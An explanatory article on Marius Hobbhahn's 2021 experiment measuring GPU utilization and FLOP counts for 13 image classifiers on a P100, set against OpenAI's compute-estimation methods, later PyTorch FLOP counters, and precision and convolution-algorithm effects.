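# Marius Hobbhahn's 2021 test of how neural network FLOP/s are measured

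## How training compute was estimated before the test

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the final version of a machine learning model. Researchers who study AI progress track it because models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and because it is easier to quantify than talent or ideas. Developers rarely publish the number, so outsiders must estimate it. In late 2021 Marius Hobbhahn tested one assumption behind these estimates, which is how much of its rated speed a chip reaches while training a neural network. He was then a doctoral student in machine learning in Tübingen and later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The group around this work became the research organisation Epoch in 2022, and Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists Hobbhahn among its seven founders, alongside Jaime Sevilla, Tamay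 Besiroglu and Lennart Heim.

### Operations, speed and utilization

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The abbreviation is also used for a count of these operations. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a speed, and differs from a count of FLOP as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres.

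Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a weight (one of the numbers that training adjusts) and adding the product to a running sum. Chips usually do both in one instruction, a multiply-add. Heim, in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), notes that some people count a multiply-add as one FLOP and others as two. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022), the team's own guide from Epoch AI, counts it as two because chipmakers usually do so when they state the speed of a GPU, the parallel processor on which most networks are trained. Mixing the conventions makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

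Training repeats two steps, a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the network computes an output from an example, such as a label for a photograph. In the backward pass, the software computes how each weight should change to bring that output closer to the right answer. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how the error depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is needed for the preceding layer's calculation. Each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, a backward-forward ratio of about 2, and training on one example takes about three times as much as its forward pass alone.

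The peak performance of a chip is the highest FLOP/s that its maker states. In a passage that Hobbhahn quotes, NVIDIA defines it for single precision as the number of cores times the clock frequency times two, where the two stands for the multiply-add. Peak performance also depends on how many bits store each number. Chips move and process 16-bit numbers (FP16, or half precision) faster than 32-bit ones (FP32, or single precision), and datasheets list a separate peak for each. For the hardware in a sample of publications, Epoch AI found an average 2017 peak of 5.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP32 and 1.87 × 10¹³ in FP16, so a wrong guess about the format can shift an estimate threefold.

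No real training run sustains the peak. The utilization rate expresses the shortfall:

utilization rate = FLOP/s achieved ÷ peak performance

Part of the loss comes from memory, which often cannot deliver numbers as fast as the chip can multiply them. When a run uses several GPUs, they also have to exchange results over slower connections. The work also has to be split evenly among thousands of small arithmetic units, and how evenly it splits depends on details such as layer size and batch size (the number of examples the chip processes together). Datasheets don't list these losses, which differ from one network to the next.

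### OpenAI's two methods

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez set out two ways to estimate training compute in *AI and Compute*, which OpenAI published in May 2018 and which became known for its claim that the compute in major training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. The methods themselves are in an appendix. The first, the operation-counting method, starts from the architecture:

training compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples × epochs

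The 2 converts multiply-adds into FLOP, the 3 covers the forward and backward passes together, and an epoch is one run through the training set. Amodei and Hernandez preferred this method and could apply it to most of the papers they examined. It doesn't work when a paper leaves out the size of a layer or the amount of data.

For a "significant minority" of papers they fell back on the GPU-time method, which ignores the architecture and starts from the hardware:

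training compute = training time × number of GPUs × peak performance × utilization rate

Papers often give the first two quantities and a datasheet gives the third, but the fourth was a guess. Amodei and Hernandez typically assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, "based on our own experience", and published no measurements to support these values. They used other values when they knew more about a particular run, for instance because they had spoken to an author. They aimed to be correct within a factor of 2–3 overall, and warned that the GPU-time method could easily be off by a factor of 2 and occasionally by more.

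VGG, a family of image classifiers from Oxford, shows how the methods fit together, because enough is known about it to use both. For the count, OpenAI's inputs are 1.2 million images, 74 epochs and 16 billion multiply-adds per forward pass:

1.2 × 10⁶ × 74 × 16 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

(OpenAI's line labels the 16 billion as FLOP and then doubles it, a small example of the confusion over multiply-adds.) For the GPU-time method, the inputs are four GPUs with a peak of 5.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, running for 15 days of 86,400 seconds. At full speed they could have done

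4 × 15 × 86,400 × 5.1 × 10¹² ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

and 33% of that is 8.7 × 10¹⁸, very close to the count. OpenAI prints a somewhat higher 10¹⁹.

The same numbers also give an implied utilization rate, which OpenAI did not publish. The count does not use the utilization rate, so dividing it by the FLOP possible at peak gives the rate the GPUs must have reached if both sets of inputs are right. For VGG, this is 8.5 ÷ 26, or about 32%.

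The apparent confirmation of the 33% depends on the 15-day training time. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, reported that training a single network took two to three weeks, depending on its architecture. Three weeks would lower the implied rate to about 23%. They also reported that four GPUs trained 3.75 times as fast as one, so dividing the work among the chips reduced their combined speed by only about 6%. Most of the gap between the implied rate and the peak must have had other causes, which would also have affected a single GPU.

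### What the other examples imply

OpenAI's appendix estimates training compute both ways for four more systems. For each, the table shows the result of the same division, first using a total recalculated from OpenAI's inputs and then using the total OpenAI printed. The printed totals are sometimes rounded, and one is plainly inconsistent with its inputs.

| System | FLOP counted from inputs | FLOP possible at peak | Implied utilization, from inputs | Implied utilization, from printed total |
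|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image classifier) | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 32% | 31% |
| VGG (image classifier) | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 32% | 32% |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 46% | 30% |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 24% | 23% |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 61% | 63% |

AlexNet, the 2012 network that drew wide attention to deep learning, matches OpenAI's assumption almost exactly. Neural Architecture Search, which trained 12,800 candidate networks on 800 GPUs, falls well below it.

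DeepSpeech2 is the only case with a direct report from the developers. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reports that the system sustained about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU on 16 GPUs, roughly 50% of peak, and 45% on a single machine with eight. Amodei therefore knew this run first-hand, and OpenAI used 50% for it instead of 33%. The operation count implies 61%, more than the developers reported, so some input is probably wrong. The error is more likely to be an operation count that is too high than a wrong training time, because the paper gives three to five days and OpenAI already used five. A shorter time would imply an even higher rate, and at three days the GPUs would have had to exceed their peak.

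OpenAI's printed total for Seq2Seq, 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, implies 30% GPU utilization. The inputs on the same line (652 million words, 0.38 billion multiply-adds per word, 7.5 epochs) give 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 46% utilization, at six FLOP per multiply-add over the forward and backward passes. Both figures conflict with the speed reported in the original paper. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported that one GPU processed about 1,700 words per second. By the same arithmetic, that GPU would have run at 3.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is above the peak of 3.5 × 10¹² that OpenAI lists for it.

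The 0.38 billion probably comes from counting one multiply-add for each of the network's 384 million parameters (its weights and similar adjustable numbers). This common shortcut overcounts here because most of the parameters are in tables that turn words into lists of numbers, and looking up a row takes no arithmetic. Based on the layer sizes that Sutskever and colleagues give, an English word needs about 32 million multiply-adds and a French word about 112 million, because only the French side has to choose among 80,000 possible output words. With these counts, the total is roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the implied utilization is about 9%.

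The assumption of 33% utilization had some basis, since it matches two of the five systems and would have produced an error of less than a factor of two for Neural Architecture Search and DeepSpeech2. If the recount of Seq2Seq is right, however, the GPU-time method overstated that model's compute by a factor of about 3.6, which is outside the range Amodei and Hernandez were aiming for. An error of that size hardly mattered for describing a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, as they were, but it would matter to somebody comparing two models from the same year.

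### Why the team wanted a measurement

Three years later, Sevilla, Hobbhahn and their colleagues faced the same problem while building a larger dataset for their project "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning". *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that they applied the two methods from OpenAI's appendix to those of the dataset's 123 systems whose papers gave no figure for compute.

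Such gaps were normal. In *Please Report Your Compute* (2023), a viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM*, members of the team pointed out that none of the award-winning papers at three leading AI conferences in 2021 had stated its compute unambiguously, such as by giving a number of FLOP. NeurIPS, one of the three, encourages authors to report their compute but typically requires only the hardware and the training setup. An outsider can use that information in the GPU-time method but still lacks the utilization rate.

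The method multiplies its four quantities, so an error in the utilization rate causes a proportional error in the result. For example, the developers of Image GPT, OpenAI's image-generating model, disclosed that one version, iGPT-L, had trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one NVIDIA V100 GPU running for 2,500 days. At the V100's FP16 peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which Epoch AI took from the datasheet, full utilization would give 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. The conventional 33% gives 8.9 × 10²¹. The rate implied for Neural Architecture Search gives 6.4 × 10²¹, while the one for DeepSpeech2 gives 1.6 × 10²², two and a half times as much, and the developers disclosed nothing that helps to choose between them. OpenAI's own appendix has the same weakness because four of its eleven estimates rely only on GPU time and the assumed 33%, with no operation count to check them against.

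More divisions like those in the table would not have settled the matter, because any error in the operation count or imprecision in the reported training time affects the implied rate. Hobbhahn wanted to measure utilization rates for different networks and GPUs experimentally. In *How to Measure FLOP/s for Neural Networks Empirically?* (2021), he trained networks with published architectures on a GPU with a known peak speed and recorded the time and the number of operations. Timing a run is straightforward. To count the operations in both the forward and backward passes, he needed a profiler, which is software that records what a program does as it runs.

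## What the experiment measured and found

Hobbhahn measured utilization rates for 13 image classifiers on one GPU, an NVIDIA Tesla P100. He published the results before a follow-up on backward-forward ratios. Epoch AI dates the follow-up to 2021, and a reader had commented on it by 13 December.

### The networks and the tools

Five of the networks were ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, and four were VGGs, with 11 to 19. The others were Wide ResNet-50-2, AlexNet, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. All are convolutional networks, so most of their arithmetic consists of multiplying small grids of weights by the values at each position in an image and adding up the products. Hobbhahn ran them in Google Colab, a service for running Python code on Google's computers, where the P100 seemed to be the default GPU. He shared his code so others could repeat the test.

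Every input had three colour channels of 224 × 224 pixels, and the networks sorted the inputs into ten classes. Some runs used batches of random numbers, and others used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The content of the inputs doesn't affect the operation count, because these networks do the same arithmetic whatever the pixel values are. Batch size can affect speed, so Hobbhahn varied it for some of the networks.

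Hobbhahn ran the networks in PyTorch, where the operations in a forward pass were easy to count. Three packages, fvcore, ptflops and pthflops, compute the number from the model and the size of an input, and PyTorch's own profiler gave a fourth count. The four counts nearly always agreed, but none seemed to include the backward pass, which should account for about two thirds of the arithmetic in training.

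To measure the backward pass, Hobbhahn tried two NVIDIA tools. The first was a profiler run together with Nsight Systems, a program that records GPU activity. He called this combination profiler_nvtx, and it supposedly counted both the forward and backward passes. The second tool, dlprof, would not install in Colab, and when he installed it on another computer he could not get FLOP information from it. All his measurements of the backward pass therefore come from profiler_nvtx.

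The tools also counted multiply-adds differently, with the three packages treating each as one FLOP and the profilers treating each as two. Hobbhahn halved the profilers' figures, reasoning that nearly all operations in a neural network are multiply-adds. He noted that halving would be wrong for other operations. NVIDIA's peak figure also counts each multiply-add as two, but he did not correct for this because he assumed that half precision had doubled the chip's speed.

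### How the profiler went wrong

The first discrepancy appeared in a forward pass on a single input. For some networks, profiler_nvtx counted far fewer FLOP than the other four methods, which agreed with one another.

Another check needed no second tool. A batch of 64 images takes 64 times as much arithmetic as one image, and a batch of 128 takes 128 times as much, so the count per image should stay the same. In some networks it did not, in either the forward or the backward pass. (A few networks had no result for 128 because the batch did not fit into the GPU's memory.)

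Hobbhahn then compared the counts operation by operation, using AlexNet as an example. Some entries matched his expectations. With one image, profiler_nvtx gave twice fvcore's figure because of the multiply-add convention, and with 64 images it gave 128 times that figure. The profiler could therefore calculate an operation's FLOP correctly, but it listed some operations with 0 FLOP and others more than once for no apparent reason. In the forward pass of VGG13, a single operation appeared 16 times. The effect on the total depends on the operation's size. If it did a tenth of the network's arithmetic, counting it 16 times would raise the total to 2.5 times its true value.

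Hobbhahn deleted the duplicate entries from the profiler's files, which made the counts for different batch sizes slightly more consistent. He could not restore the operations that the profiler had missed, and he attributed all the remaining inconsistencies to them.

If the cleaning removed every duplicate and nothing else, the repaired counts can be too low but not too high. An undercount also makes the calculated utilization rate lower than the real one, because the calculation includes the time the GPU spent on the missing operations but leaves out their FLOP.

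### The backward-forward ratio

In the operation-by-operation data, convolutional layers and linear layers (in which every output depends on every input) had a backward-forward ratio of 2:1. The ratio was 1:1 for three operations that have no weights to adjust: ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; and pooling, which shrinks an image by merging neighbouring values. Because convolutional and linear layers account for the vast majority of the arithmetic, the ratio for a whole network should be very close to 2:1.

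Hobbhahn also calculated the ratio from the totals for a single example, a batch and an epoch. Most results were around 2:1. He attributed some of the exceptions to missing operations, and assumed that the profiler had miscounted one type of layer in the outliers, MobileNet and EfficientNet. The totals are weaker evidence than the individual operations, because a layer that the profiler missed in only one pass shifts the ratio of the totals but not the ratios for layers it recorded correctly in both.

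### The utilization rates

Hobbhahn calculated utilization in four ways. The one he called "theory" used the profiler only for the time:

theory = 3 × forward-pass FLOP from fvcore ÷ (GPU time × peak performance)

The factor of 3 is the one in OpenAI's operation-counting method. The other three calculations used the repaired count for both passes:

one, batch or epoch = forward and backward FLOP from profiler_nvtx ÷ (GPU time × peak performance)

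Their names give the amount of work that he measured, which was one example, one batch or one epoch. To see what the theory method involves, take the 16 billion multiply-adds per image that OpenAI used for VGG. An epoch of 10,000 images then takes

3 × 16 × 10⁹ × 10,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds

and the utilization rate is this number divided by what the P100 could have done at its peak in the measured time.

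For most networks, the realistic rates lay between 0.3 and 0.75. The batch and epoch methods usually gave very similar results, and the theory method was often close to both. Running a single example was much less efficient, as Hobbhahn had expected, since larger batches are meant to keep more of the GPU busy.

MobileNet and EfficientNet were far outside this range, at about 0.04 or less, and their rates were low in all four calculations. Hobbhahn considered these rates implausible and attributed them to how the profiler counted operations in a layer type called the inverted bottleneck. He also noted the irony that the two networks designed to save computation had the least efficient results.

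The agreement between theory and measurement supports the operation count and the shortcut of multiplying the forward pass by three. It is weaker evidence for the rates themselves, because all four formulas divide by a measured GPU time and the same peak performance. An error in the peak would change every result by the same factor, so the results would still agree.

OpenAI's assumed 33% is near the bottom of the range, but OpenAI meant it for runs on several GPUs, where rates tend to be lower, and Hobbhahn used only one. The upper end of the range is 2.5 times the lower end, so anyone who applies the GPU-time method to a similar network without knowing where in the range it falls could still be wrong by that much.

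Batch size affected training time less than Hobbhahn had expected. In four of the five networks he compared, larger batches shortened training only minimally, and VGG13 was an exception he could not explain. One possible reason is that he measured the time the GPU spent computing instead of the elapsed time. Larger batches may mainly reduce the overhead between GPU operations, which his measurement would not have included. If so, utilization calculated from elapsed time, which is what developers report as training time, would be lower than his figures.

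Hobbhahn wrote that he had no earlier experience in estimating FLOP and that "rookie mistakes" were very possible, and he asked readers for help. When a reader of his LessWrong post later asked whether the profiling methods had become more precise, the reply was "I have not tested it since then." The person replying added that several projects had tried to improve PyTorch's profilers, but did not know their results. In its guide to estimating compute, Epoch AI used the 30–75% range and warned readers to be cautious with profiler estimates.

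### Whether better counters exist now

In 2022, Horace He published a more reliable way to count the FLOPs in the backward pass. In *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, he complained that none of the many existing counters could do this and presented one that could, in 130 lines of Python. He posted an updated version on 20 October 2022 under his user name, Chillee.

Earlier counters worked from an incomplete description of the program, such as a list of the network's layers or a trace of its forward pass. Horace He's counter works at PyTorch's dispatcher, the component that every operation passes through before it runs. The counter intercepts each operation and lets it run. If it has a formula for that type of operation, it calculates the FLOP from the sizes of the inputs and outputs and adds the result to a total. The backward pass's operations also go through the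 dispatcher, so the counter handles them the same way.

In the discussion below the proposal, a user who traced LeNet-5, an early image classifier, found that each linear layer used two matrix multiplications in the backward pass and one in the forward pass, a small confirmation of Hobbhahn's ratio. The first layer of ResNet-18, Horace He's own example, is an exception. Its backward pass takes only as much arithmetic as its forward pass because no gradient needs to be calculated for the input image. Doubling the forward count for the whole network would therefore overstate its backward pass by about 0.1 billion FLOP.

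The counter's first version treated a multiply-add as one operation but labelled the result FLOP, so its totals were half what they should have been under the usual convention. A reply pointed this out and linked to a corrected version by soumith, *Horace's flop counter, but with flops metric fixed correctly*. The corrected results matched those of the counter in XLA, a compiler for machine learning programs. The counter was also slow, adding 30–40 microseconds per operation, while PyTorch's profiler adds less than one. Someone measuring utilization with it should therefore count the operations in one run and time another.

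PyTorch later adopted the counter as a standard component in a change titled *Add flop counter utility (#95751)*. TorchBench's developers, who maintain PyTorch's collection of performance tests, added it to replace fvcore, because fvcore covers only the forward pass. Today, Hobbhahn could count both passes of his networks without using profiler_nvtx or assuming the ratio between them.

PyTorch's FLOP counter still has gaps. Its result is a theoretical count and "not a hardware performance measurement", according to PyTorch's *torch.utils* documentation (2023), last updated in July 2026. It includes the backward pass only if that pass runs while the counter is active. It counts 2 × m × n × k FLOP for multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, even if the GPU uses a shortcut or skips some elements. If an operation has no formula, PyTorch may break it down into operations that have one.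 Otherwise, the operation counts as zero. The development version described on the page for PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* can list certain complex operations that it skipped, but ordinary operations without a formula still count as zero.

Zeros like these matter little if the missing operations are small. *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True* reports a user's test of PyTorch's older profiler with twelve operations on tables of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers. The profiler recorded nine of the operations as zero, including division and square roots. The one matrix multiplication took 2 billion FLOP. At one FLOP per number, the nine missing operations would have added 9 million, or less than half a percent of that.

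*SOLAR* (2026), a paper on predicting the best speed a GPU program could reach, reports results for fvcore and ptflops on 100 tasks from the first level of KernelBench, a set of GPU programming problems. Fvcore returned zero for 40 tasks and failed on three, and ptflops returned zero for 37 and failed on two. *SOLAR* attributes the zeros to operations that handle each number separately, which account for little of the arithmetic in networks like Hobbhahn's. His finding that several packages count the forward pass correctly can therefore hold for convolutional networks even though the packages miss many kinds of operation.

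FLOP-counting packages do not agree on every newer design. *Similarity-Aware Selective State-Space Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2025) used two packages to measure the parts of a network that matches points between images. For a standard image-processing component, ptflops and a newer package called calflops agreed to within 0.1%. For the paper's own new component, ptflops counted 27.54 million FLOP and calflops 3.84 billion, about 140 times as many. Packages that recognise only PyTorch's predefined layers can miss most of the operations in a component its developers wrote themselves.

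PyTorch's new counter did better in a small comparison. *RF-DETR* (2025), a paper on object detection in images, checked it against published figures for three detection networks. The counter was within about 1% for two, while calflops matched one of these and exceeded the other by 11%. For the third, LW-DETR, the new counter gave nearly twice the published number, probably because LW-DETR's developers had counted each multiply-add as one FLOP. The published figures cover only the forward pass, so the comparison does not test the counter's main advantage.

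Another approach uses counters built into the GPU instead of formulas. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) estimated utilization at NVIDIA from the share of clock cycles in which a chip's tensor cores (circuits that only multiply matrices) were active, adjusted for the chip's clock speed. They compared the results with those from the formulas in Megatron-LM, a widely used program for training language models, on 608 training jobs, and found two errors in the formulas. In one job on 288 GPUs, the formula gave a utilization of 54.27% and the hardware counters 25.58%, because the formula was based on lists of 2,048 numbers in parts of the network where the lists had only 512. Correcting this lowered the formula's result to 18.45%, seven percentage points below the counters' figure.

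In a separate job, the formula gave a rate of 26%, which was too low compared with the 34% measured from the hardware. To save memory, the program discarded intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputed them during the backward pass. Each training step therefore took about four times the arithmetic of a forward pass, but the formula, like Hobbhahn's theory method, was based on three times. Including the repeated work raised the formula's result to 33%.

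Hardware counters have limits too. They count operations on the zeros that a GPU adds to fill out matrices of awkward sizes, which can increase the total by more than half for small matrices. This method also couldn't determine what Hobbhahn's P100 was doing, because that chip had no tensor cores, which NVIDIA introduced in the next generation.

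## Whether the measured utilization rates are right

A better counter would have corrected the number of operations in Hobbhahn's test, but not the peak performance he divided it by. He chose that peak based on an assumption about number formats that was probably wrong. If it was wrong, a consistent calculation would double his utilization rates.

### Multiply-adds and half precision

Hobbhahn counted each multiply-add as one operation, while NVIDIA counts it as two in its peak figure. He expected this mismatch to cancel out because he believed that PyTorch automatically converts single-precision numbers to half precision during training, which would double the chip's speed.

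The cancellation works if the belief is true. NVIDIA lists a peak of 10.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP32 and 21.2 × 10¹² in FP16 for the P100 version with NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. If a run takes t seconds and consists of M multiply-adds, its utilization rate in FP16 is

2M ÷ (t × 21.2 × 10¹²) = M ÷ (t × 10.6 × 10¹²)

The right-hand side counts each multiply-add once and divides by the FP32 peak, so the two departures from consistency cancel. For a run in FP32, however, the rate is twice as high:

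2M ÷ (t × 10.6 × 10¹²)

The P100's specifications confirm that its FP32 peak counts each multiply-add as two operations. The University of Toronto's *Hardware Sensitivity* page lists 3,584 cores and a maximum clock rate of 1,480 MHz for the 16 GB P100. Multiplying these gives 5.3 × 10¹² per second, about half the peak. According to the guide to NVIDIA's *Achieved FLOPs* measurement, the peak is a valid upper limit only if multiply-adds are counted this way. Counting a multiply-add as one operation without changing the peak therefore limits measured FP32 utilization to 50%, as long as the chip performs every multiply-add in the count.

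PyTorch's documentation contradicts the belief about automatic conversion. When PyTorch (2020) announced built-in support for mixed precision, which uses FP16 for some operations and FP32 for others, it gave FP32 as the default for training. According to the documentation for the *Automatic Mixed Precision package*, the conversion applies only in the parts of a program where the user switches it on, and Hobbhahn did not mention doing so. PyTorch did lower precision by default on NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, which are newer than the P100. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* notes, matrix multiplications and convolutions on those GPUs used only the first 10 bits of each number's mantissa (its significant digits).

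Even deliberately switching to FP16 might not have doubled the speed. In a PyTorch forum thread, *CNN fp16 slower than fp32 on Tesla P100*, a reply apparently written by a PyTorch developer said "we disabled FP16 math on P100" because it was numerically unstable. PyTorch stored the numbers in 16 bits but converted them to 32 before calculating. The reply is weak evidence about 2021, because the thread is undated and PyTorch did not always work this way. *removing CUDA_HALF_INSTRUCTIONS and enabling hgemm only for P100* (soumith, 2016) had turned on half-precision matrix multiplication for that chip. In another thread, *Training with Half Precision*, a user reported that FP16 was about 15% faster on a P100 or Titan X for every architecture they had tried. Moving half as many bytes could produce a gain of that size even if the arithmetic were no faster.

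Hobbhahn's runs therefore more likely used FP32, which would change his utilization range from 0.3–0.75 to 0.6–1.5. Values above 1 look impossible because no chip can exceed its peak, so either this correction is wrong or the FLOP count overstates how much arithmetic the chip did.

### A check against TensorFlow's benchmarks

An independent set of P100 measurements helps decide between these explanations. In May 2017 the developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, timed the training of several image classifiers on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100s. TensorFlow's *Benchmarks* page gives the speeds in images per second, including those for a single GPU. The developers ran each test five times, averaging 100 training steps after 10 warm-up steps each time. The runs used here trained on artificial data instead of images so that reading from disk would not slow the GPU.

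The arithmetic done per second is each of these speeds times the multiply-adds per image that OpenAI listed, times three for the forward and backward passes. The table shows this rate as a fraction of the FP32 peak of 10.6 × 10¹². Neither source published this calculation.

| Network | Images per second | Multiply-adds per forward pass | Rate if a multiply-add is one FLOP | Rate if it is two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
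| ResNet-152 | 91.8 | 11.4 billion | 30% | 59% |
| AlexNet | 2,987 | 0.75 billion | 63% | 127% |
| VGG16 | 154 | 16 billion | 70% | 139% |

The inputs are not exact. OpenAI gave one number for VGG without saying which version it meant. Counting VGG16's layers one by one gives about 15.5 billion, which lowers VGG's rates to 67% and 135%. AlexNet also exists in slightly different versions. Neither uncertainty is large enough to bring the rates in the last column below 100%.

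All three one-FLOP rates fall within Hobbhahn's range, with ResNet-152 at the bottom and VGG16 near the top. We would expect this if his P100 ran in FP32 and he divided multiply-adds by the FP32 peak. If half precision had doubled the speed, his formula should have given about 140% for VGG16. *TensorFlow Benchmarks and a New High-Performance Guide* (Gordon, 2017) described expanding support for FP16 as future work, so the TensorFlow runs were probably in FP32.

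The match is only suggestive. The two tests used different software four years apart, and TensorFlow's speeds come from elapsed time, while Hobbhahn measured GPU time. He also did not state which version of the P100 Colab gave him or what peak he used. The PCIe version has an FP32 peak of 9.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 12% lower than the NVLink version's. The error would be larger if he had divided by the FP16 peak while the chip calculated in FP32. His rates would then need to be doubled, and the top of the range would reach 150%, which is hard to believe even with the shortcuts described below.

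For somebody estimating training compute, the convention for counting multiply-adds matters more than the exact utilization percentage. A P100 training ResNet-152 at TensorFlow's speed processes 7.9 million images in a day, which takes 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP when a multiply-add counts as two. The GPU-time method with a 30% rate and the FP32 peak gives 2.7 × 10¹⁷. This estimate is half as large as the operation count because the 30% rate counts each multiply-add as one FLOP.

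Hobbhahn was surprised that batch size made so little difference, but the effect was also small in the benchmarks. Doubling the batch from 32 to 64 images sped up ResNet-152 by 11% and VGG16 by 7%. The benchmarks measured elapsed time, whereas Hobbhahn used GPU time, so his choice of measure is not needed to explain a small effect, at least between batches of this size.

### How a rate can exceed 100%

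The formula for counting operations assumes that the GPU calculates a convolution in the most direct way. *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lavin and Gray, 2015) showed how to get the same result with far fewer multiplications, using a method Shmuel Winograd had worked out decades earlier.

The idea is easiest to see in one dimension. A filter with three weights, g₀, g₁ and g₂, slides along four input values, d₀ to d₃, and produces two outputs:

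y₁ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂

y₂ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂

Calculated directly, the outputs take six multiplications. Winograd's method calculates four products instead:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) × g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) × (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) × (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

m₄ = (d₁ − d₃) × g₂

The outputs are then y₁ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and y₂ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄. The method needs extra additions, but the GPU can calculate the sums of weights once and reuse them across the whole image.

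The saving is larger in two dimensions. For a 3 × 3 filter and a 2 × 2 block of outputs, the direct method takes 36 multiplications and Winograd's takes 16, which is 2.25 times fewer. With 4 × 4 blocks the numbers are 144 and 36, a factor of four. In a layer with many channels, the extra additions are a small part of the work, because the GPU spreads them over all the channels. Larger blocks need more additions and lose numerical accuracy, which limits how large the blocks can usefully be. Lavin and Gray also derived a version for the backward pass that calculates the weight gradients with 2.25 times fewer multiplications.

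VGG16 is well suited to this shortcut because all its convolutions use 3 × 3 filters. If the GPU used the 2 × 2 version throughout, the table's 139% would mean that it actually performed multiply-adds at about 62% of its peak rate, ignoring the extra additions. ResNet-152 does only about half its arithmetic in 3 × 3 layers and most of the rest in 1 × 1 layers, where the method saves nothing, so its lower rate fits the same explanation. Winograd's method is a likely cause of the high rates, but this is unconfirmed because TensorFlow's page does not record which convolution algorithm the software used.

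A utilization rate can therefore be calculated in two ways. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, calls them model FLOPs utilization and hardware FLOPs utilization. The model rate divides the nominal FLOP, which the architecture requires on paper, by the FLOP the chip could have performed at peak. The hardware rate uses the executed FLOP, which the chip actually performs, in place of the nominal FLOP. Only the hardware rate is capped at 100%. Fast convolution makes the model rate higher than the hardware rate, and recomputing intermediate results to save memory makes it lower.

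The GPU-time method must use the nominal rate for its results to be comparable with operation counts. Hobbhahn's theory method measured this rate, apart from the factor of two. His other three methods relied on a profiler, which reports nominal FLOP if it uses a formula and executed FLOP if it reads the chip's counters.

### MobileNet and EfficientNet

Hobbhahn attributed the low utilization rates of MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 to how the profiler counts inverted bottlenecks. That explanation cannot account for the low rates from the theory method, which used the profiler only to measure time. If the true rates were normal, the profiler must have overstated the time about tenfold.

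The networks may simply have run that inefficiently. An inverted bottleneck first expands the number of channels with a 1 × 1 convolution, then applies a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution, and finally reduces the number of channels again. In an ordinary convolution, every output channel draws on every input channel, so the chip can use each number it loads hundreds of times. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately. For each output value, the chip has to read about one new input (4 bytes in FP32) and write one result (another 4 bytes), and it does only nine multiply-adds in between:

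18 FLOP ÷ 8 bytes = 2.25 FLOP per byte

NVIDIA lists the 16 GB P100's memory bandwidth as 732 gigabytes per second. To reach its FP32 peak of 9.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the PCIe version must therefore do about 13 FLOP for every byte it moves. A depthwise layer does only about a sixth of that, so even with perfect software it could reach only 18% of peak, or 9% when a multiply-add counts as one FLOP. The 12 GB version has a bandwidth of 549 gigabytes per second, so its limit is lower.

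Depthwise layers contain only a small part of an inverted bottleneck's arithmetic, so their limit does not apply to the whole network. But memory access also slows other steps. In the discussion of *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, one participant named batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, and activation functions such as ReLU. These steps read and write every value but add almost nothing to the FLOP count.

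A rough calculation for one block suggests that memory traffic could account for most of the drop in utilization from ordinary networks. The block is an inverted bottleneck that expands 32 channels to 192 and then reduces them to 32, and the calculation assumes that each step reads its inputs and writes its outputs once. At each position in the image, the three convolutions take about 28,000 FLOP, which the PCIe P100 could do in 3.0 nanoseconds at peak. Waiting for memory in the depthwise layer, the normalization and the activations raises the total to about 13.5 nanoseconds. The utilization rate is then 22%, or 11% in Hobbhahn's convention. His measured rates were lower still, by a factor of almost three. Poorly optimized software for depthwise layers or an error in the timing might explain the remaining gap.

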